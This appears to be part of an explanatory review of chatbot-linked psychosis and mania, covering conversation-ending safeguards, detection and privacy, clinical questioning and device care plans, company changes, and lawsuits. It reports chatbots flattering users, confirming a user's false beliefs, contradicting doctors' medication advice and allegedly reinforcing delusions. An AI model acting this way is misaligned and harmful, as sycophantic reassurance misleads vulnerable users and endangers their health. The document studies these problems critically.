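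Some developers have the model refuse to continue once a dangerous subject comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite research in which people did worse when therapy ended prematurely, and note that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt the effort to calm someone down. They acknowledge that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. People who leave therapy early may already have been doing badly. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments comparing different ways of ending a conversation.

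### When redirection feels like rejection

Valethrum, who writes as both a clinician and a member of an AI companion community, reports that users commonly complain about these interruptions, in which the chatbot suddenly breaks off and suggests that they eat something or take a break. To someone who feels that only the chatbot understands them, this comes across as "a system betrayal, not an actual act of care". Valethrum argues that many of the people most at risk feel the betrayal more sharply because they have a history of social rejection.

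Some users then go quiet. Others apologise for talking too much, and the chatbot assures them that they are wonderful and it loves talking to them. Valethrum thinks that alternating rejection with reassurance strengthens the attachment that the interruption was meant to weaken. This is plausible, and it fits Morrin and colleagues' warning that intrusive safeguards may drive users away. But the evidence is a complaint that valethrum has noticed in one community. It does not show how many people react this way or whether they become more attached afterwards.

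A digital safety plan partly answers the objection, because Maya would have asked for the interruption herself and chosen its wording. Valethrum adds that companion communities already have something similar. Their members write documents with safe words, grounding practices and steps for escalation, and give the AI explicit permission to refuse and disagree. Valethrum gives no outcome data either, and a model that has permission to disagree may still not do so.

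Valethrum would also have users do more of the checking themselves. One idea is a compulsory introduction that teaches new users that the system tends to agree with them. Another is a button that checks a claim "in a clean context", without the conversation that led to it. Brooks's experience lends the button some support, since it took a fresh conversation with Gemini to undo the beliefs ChatGPT had kept confirming. The button would still help only if the user chose to press it and accepted the answer.

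To show that emotionally attached users are not naive, valethrum cites an Anthropic survey of 80,508 Claude users. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as the average respondent to worry about becoming dependent. This is a fair reason not to treat every attachment as a danger, but it applies less to psychosis or mania, since both can take away the insight people need to monitor themselves.

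### What detection costs in privacy

A chatbot can respond to early signs of illness only if some system checks for them. To detect that Maya has been awake for two nights, the software has to store and compare the times of her messages. To identify song lyrics as a warning sign for her, it needs a record of what she believed when she was last ill. She might not want her employer, an insurer or even her sister to have this information.

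Maya would at least be giving it voluntarily. Morrin and colleagues also ask developers to build general detection, which would apply to everyone. The system would have to scan the messages of people who have never been ill to infer who might be, and it would sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI admits of its own detection. For example, a chatbot might keep asking a novelist about sleep because it mistook a paranoid narrator's words for the novelist's own.

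Better software would not fully solve the problem, because a person's state is hard to judge from a transcript. Morrin and colleagues observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while someone whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. A detector that analyses only text could therefore miss patients at high risk and intrude on people who pose no danger.

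OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't specify how long. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A mistaken note about someone's mental state could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in unrelated conversations.

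Au Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping secure logs of conversations that investigators could examine after a serious incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They concede that this conflicts with confidentiality, given how much people tell chatbots about their mental health. For research that links transcripts to hospital records, Morrin and colleagues want patients' consent, as little data as possible, and separate storage for anything that identifies a person. These precautions suit a study with volunteers better than a system that monitors hundreds of millions of users.

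### Asking about chatbots in the clinic

Clinicians can begin without waiting for developers. Au Yeung and colleagues propose taking a "technological history", alongside the usual questions about alcohol and drugs, when someone has new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour. The clinician asks which AI systems the person uses, how long and how often they use them, whether they do so at night, and whether they use text, voice or a companion app. The clinician also asks what the conversations are about, whether the person has named the chatbot, thinks it sentient or feels romantically attached to it, and whether it has influenced any important belief or decision. Finally, the clinician asks how using it affects work, relationships and self-care, and what happens when the person stops for a while.

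Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas would ask whether the patient is secretive about the conversations. The clinician on Doximity suggests the question "Who are you chatting with at 2 a.m.?"

Nobody in this group reports a trial showing that these questions improve patients' health. The questions can turn up useful information, as when the 19-year-old's team learned about Noah. They take a few minutes and carry little risk, so asking them requires less evidence than a new drug would.

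In a survey by the American Psychological Association, more than three-quarters of psychologists had patients who discussed using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Fifteen per cent said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions from chatbot use, and 36 per cent reported some dependency. These figures are based on psychologists' impressions of their own patients and can't be used to calculate how often these problems occur. The association's guide advises patients to verify what a chatbot tells them and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or other people.

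A chat transcript can show much more than a patient's summary, and the Danish student's helped to settle his diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend reviewing transcripts if the patient consents. But no clinic could read a conversation as long as Brooks's for every patient, and a transcript may contain private details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Rereading it could also draw a patient back into the story while the belief is still strong.

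Wallace, in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, matches the clinician's response to the severity of the problem. If AI use has become part of a habit such as compulsive checking, therapy can address it within the existing treatment plan. If psychosis or mania is emerging, the clinician should manage the risk directly and assess the patient's condition first-hand. This is sensible, because studying a chat transcript takes time that the clinician could use to ask a manic patient about driving or money.

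### The "no ChatGPT" care plan

The London hospital that treated the man with drug-induced mania went further and stopped him from using chatbots. Shah and Morrin report that his family had first restricted his access to his laptop. Staff then wrote a device care plan, recorded in his notes as "no ChatGPT". They saw it as similar to other ways of calming a patient's surroundings during an acute episode, such as reducing harsh noise and light or adding structure to the day.

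Staff had detained him under section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows compulsory admission in England and Wales for up to 28 days. They needed a legal as well as a medical justification for cutting off his access to the chatbot, which limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Shah and Morrin consider the restriction proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, and ChatGPT's answers had been contradicting his doctors' advice about medication. The restriction was temporary and specific, and staff kept it under review.

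When he went home, he had regained enough insight to recognise that the conversations had amplified his ideas and caused conflict with his family. The restriction continued with his consent and his partner's support, and he later used chatbots less without giving them up. The change from a compulsory to a voluntary limit is probably the most useful part of the case for other clinicians.

The case doesn't show that the restriction helped, because so much else changed at the same time. A ban could do harm if the chatbot is a patient's main source of comfort and nobody offers a replacement. The team treating the 19-year-old allowed for this by combining limits on Noah with a peer group. A ban is also harder to enforce at home than on a ward, where staff can control which devices a patient has.

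Partial limits may suit more people. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip list prolonged, night-time and solitary use among the risk factors that people can probably change. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend structured limits, better sleep and more human company, but add that researchers still need to test ways to prevent AI psychosis. Protecting sleep has the best rationale of these measures, because a rule against using a chatbot after midnight could help even if sycophancy turned out to be harmless.

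### What companies have changed

OpenAI has published the most detail about its changes. More than 170 clinicians worked on its October 2025 update, drawn from a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the model's answers, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also began to send sensitive conversations to safer models and gave users more access to crisis lines.

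On OpenAI's own automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92 per cent of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, up from 27 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. This is good evidence that the replies changed as OpenAI intended, but not that fewer users became ill.

Two later features would have been useful to Maya if they had covered mania. The safety summaries of May 2026 cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI says it may next use similar methods for biology and cyber safety, but it does not mention psychosis.

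The other feature is Trusted Contact, also from May 2026, which connects a user at risk of suicide or self-harm with someone they have chosen. It is optional, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. A patient could set it up with a clinician while well, following the same reasoning as the digital safety plan. But the feature may not activate for someone in a manic episode, who may feel wonderful and have no thoughts of suicide.

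### Regulators, courts and a charity

In the United States, state attorneys general have put the most pressure on developers. In December 2025, they wrote to the lawyers of 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the makers of several companion apps, and demanded stronger safeguards against harmful output. The letter wasn't binding, but on 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts.

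The eight states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), originally from the newsletter Platformer). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also mentions the deception of adults. Torres, Brooks and Biesma were all adults, so protections for teenagers would not have covered them.

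The states are using consumer protection law. If they argue that OpenAI misled customers about safety, they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular person's psychosis, which is the hardest part of a private claim. A victory could force changes to chatbots without establishing whether they cause psychosis.

In Britain, Au Yeung and colleagues want to adapt the Yellow Card scheme, which patients and professionals use to report suspected side effects of medicines to the national regulator. A chatbot version could reveal a cluster of similar reports after a model update. Each report would need to identify the model and the date, since developers change their products often. The reports would have the same selection problems as the press cases, but the scheme would have given Brooks, who complained to ChatGPT itself, a way to report the problem outside the company.

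The mental health charity Mind launched a year-long commission in 2026 on how AI affects vulnerable people and wider society. The commission can collect evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot require developers to hand over data. Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to have that power, and call for rules on what companies must disclose, a right for outside auditors to examine their systems, and a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities.
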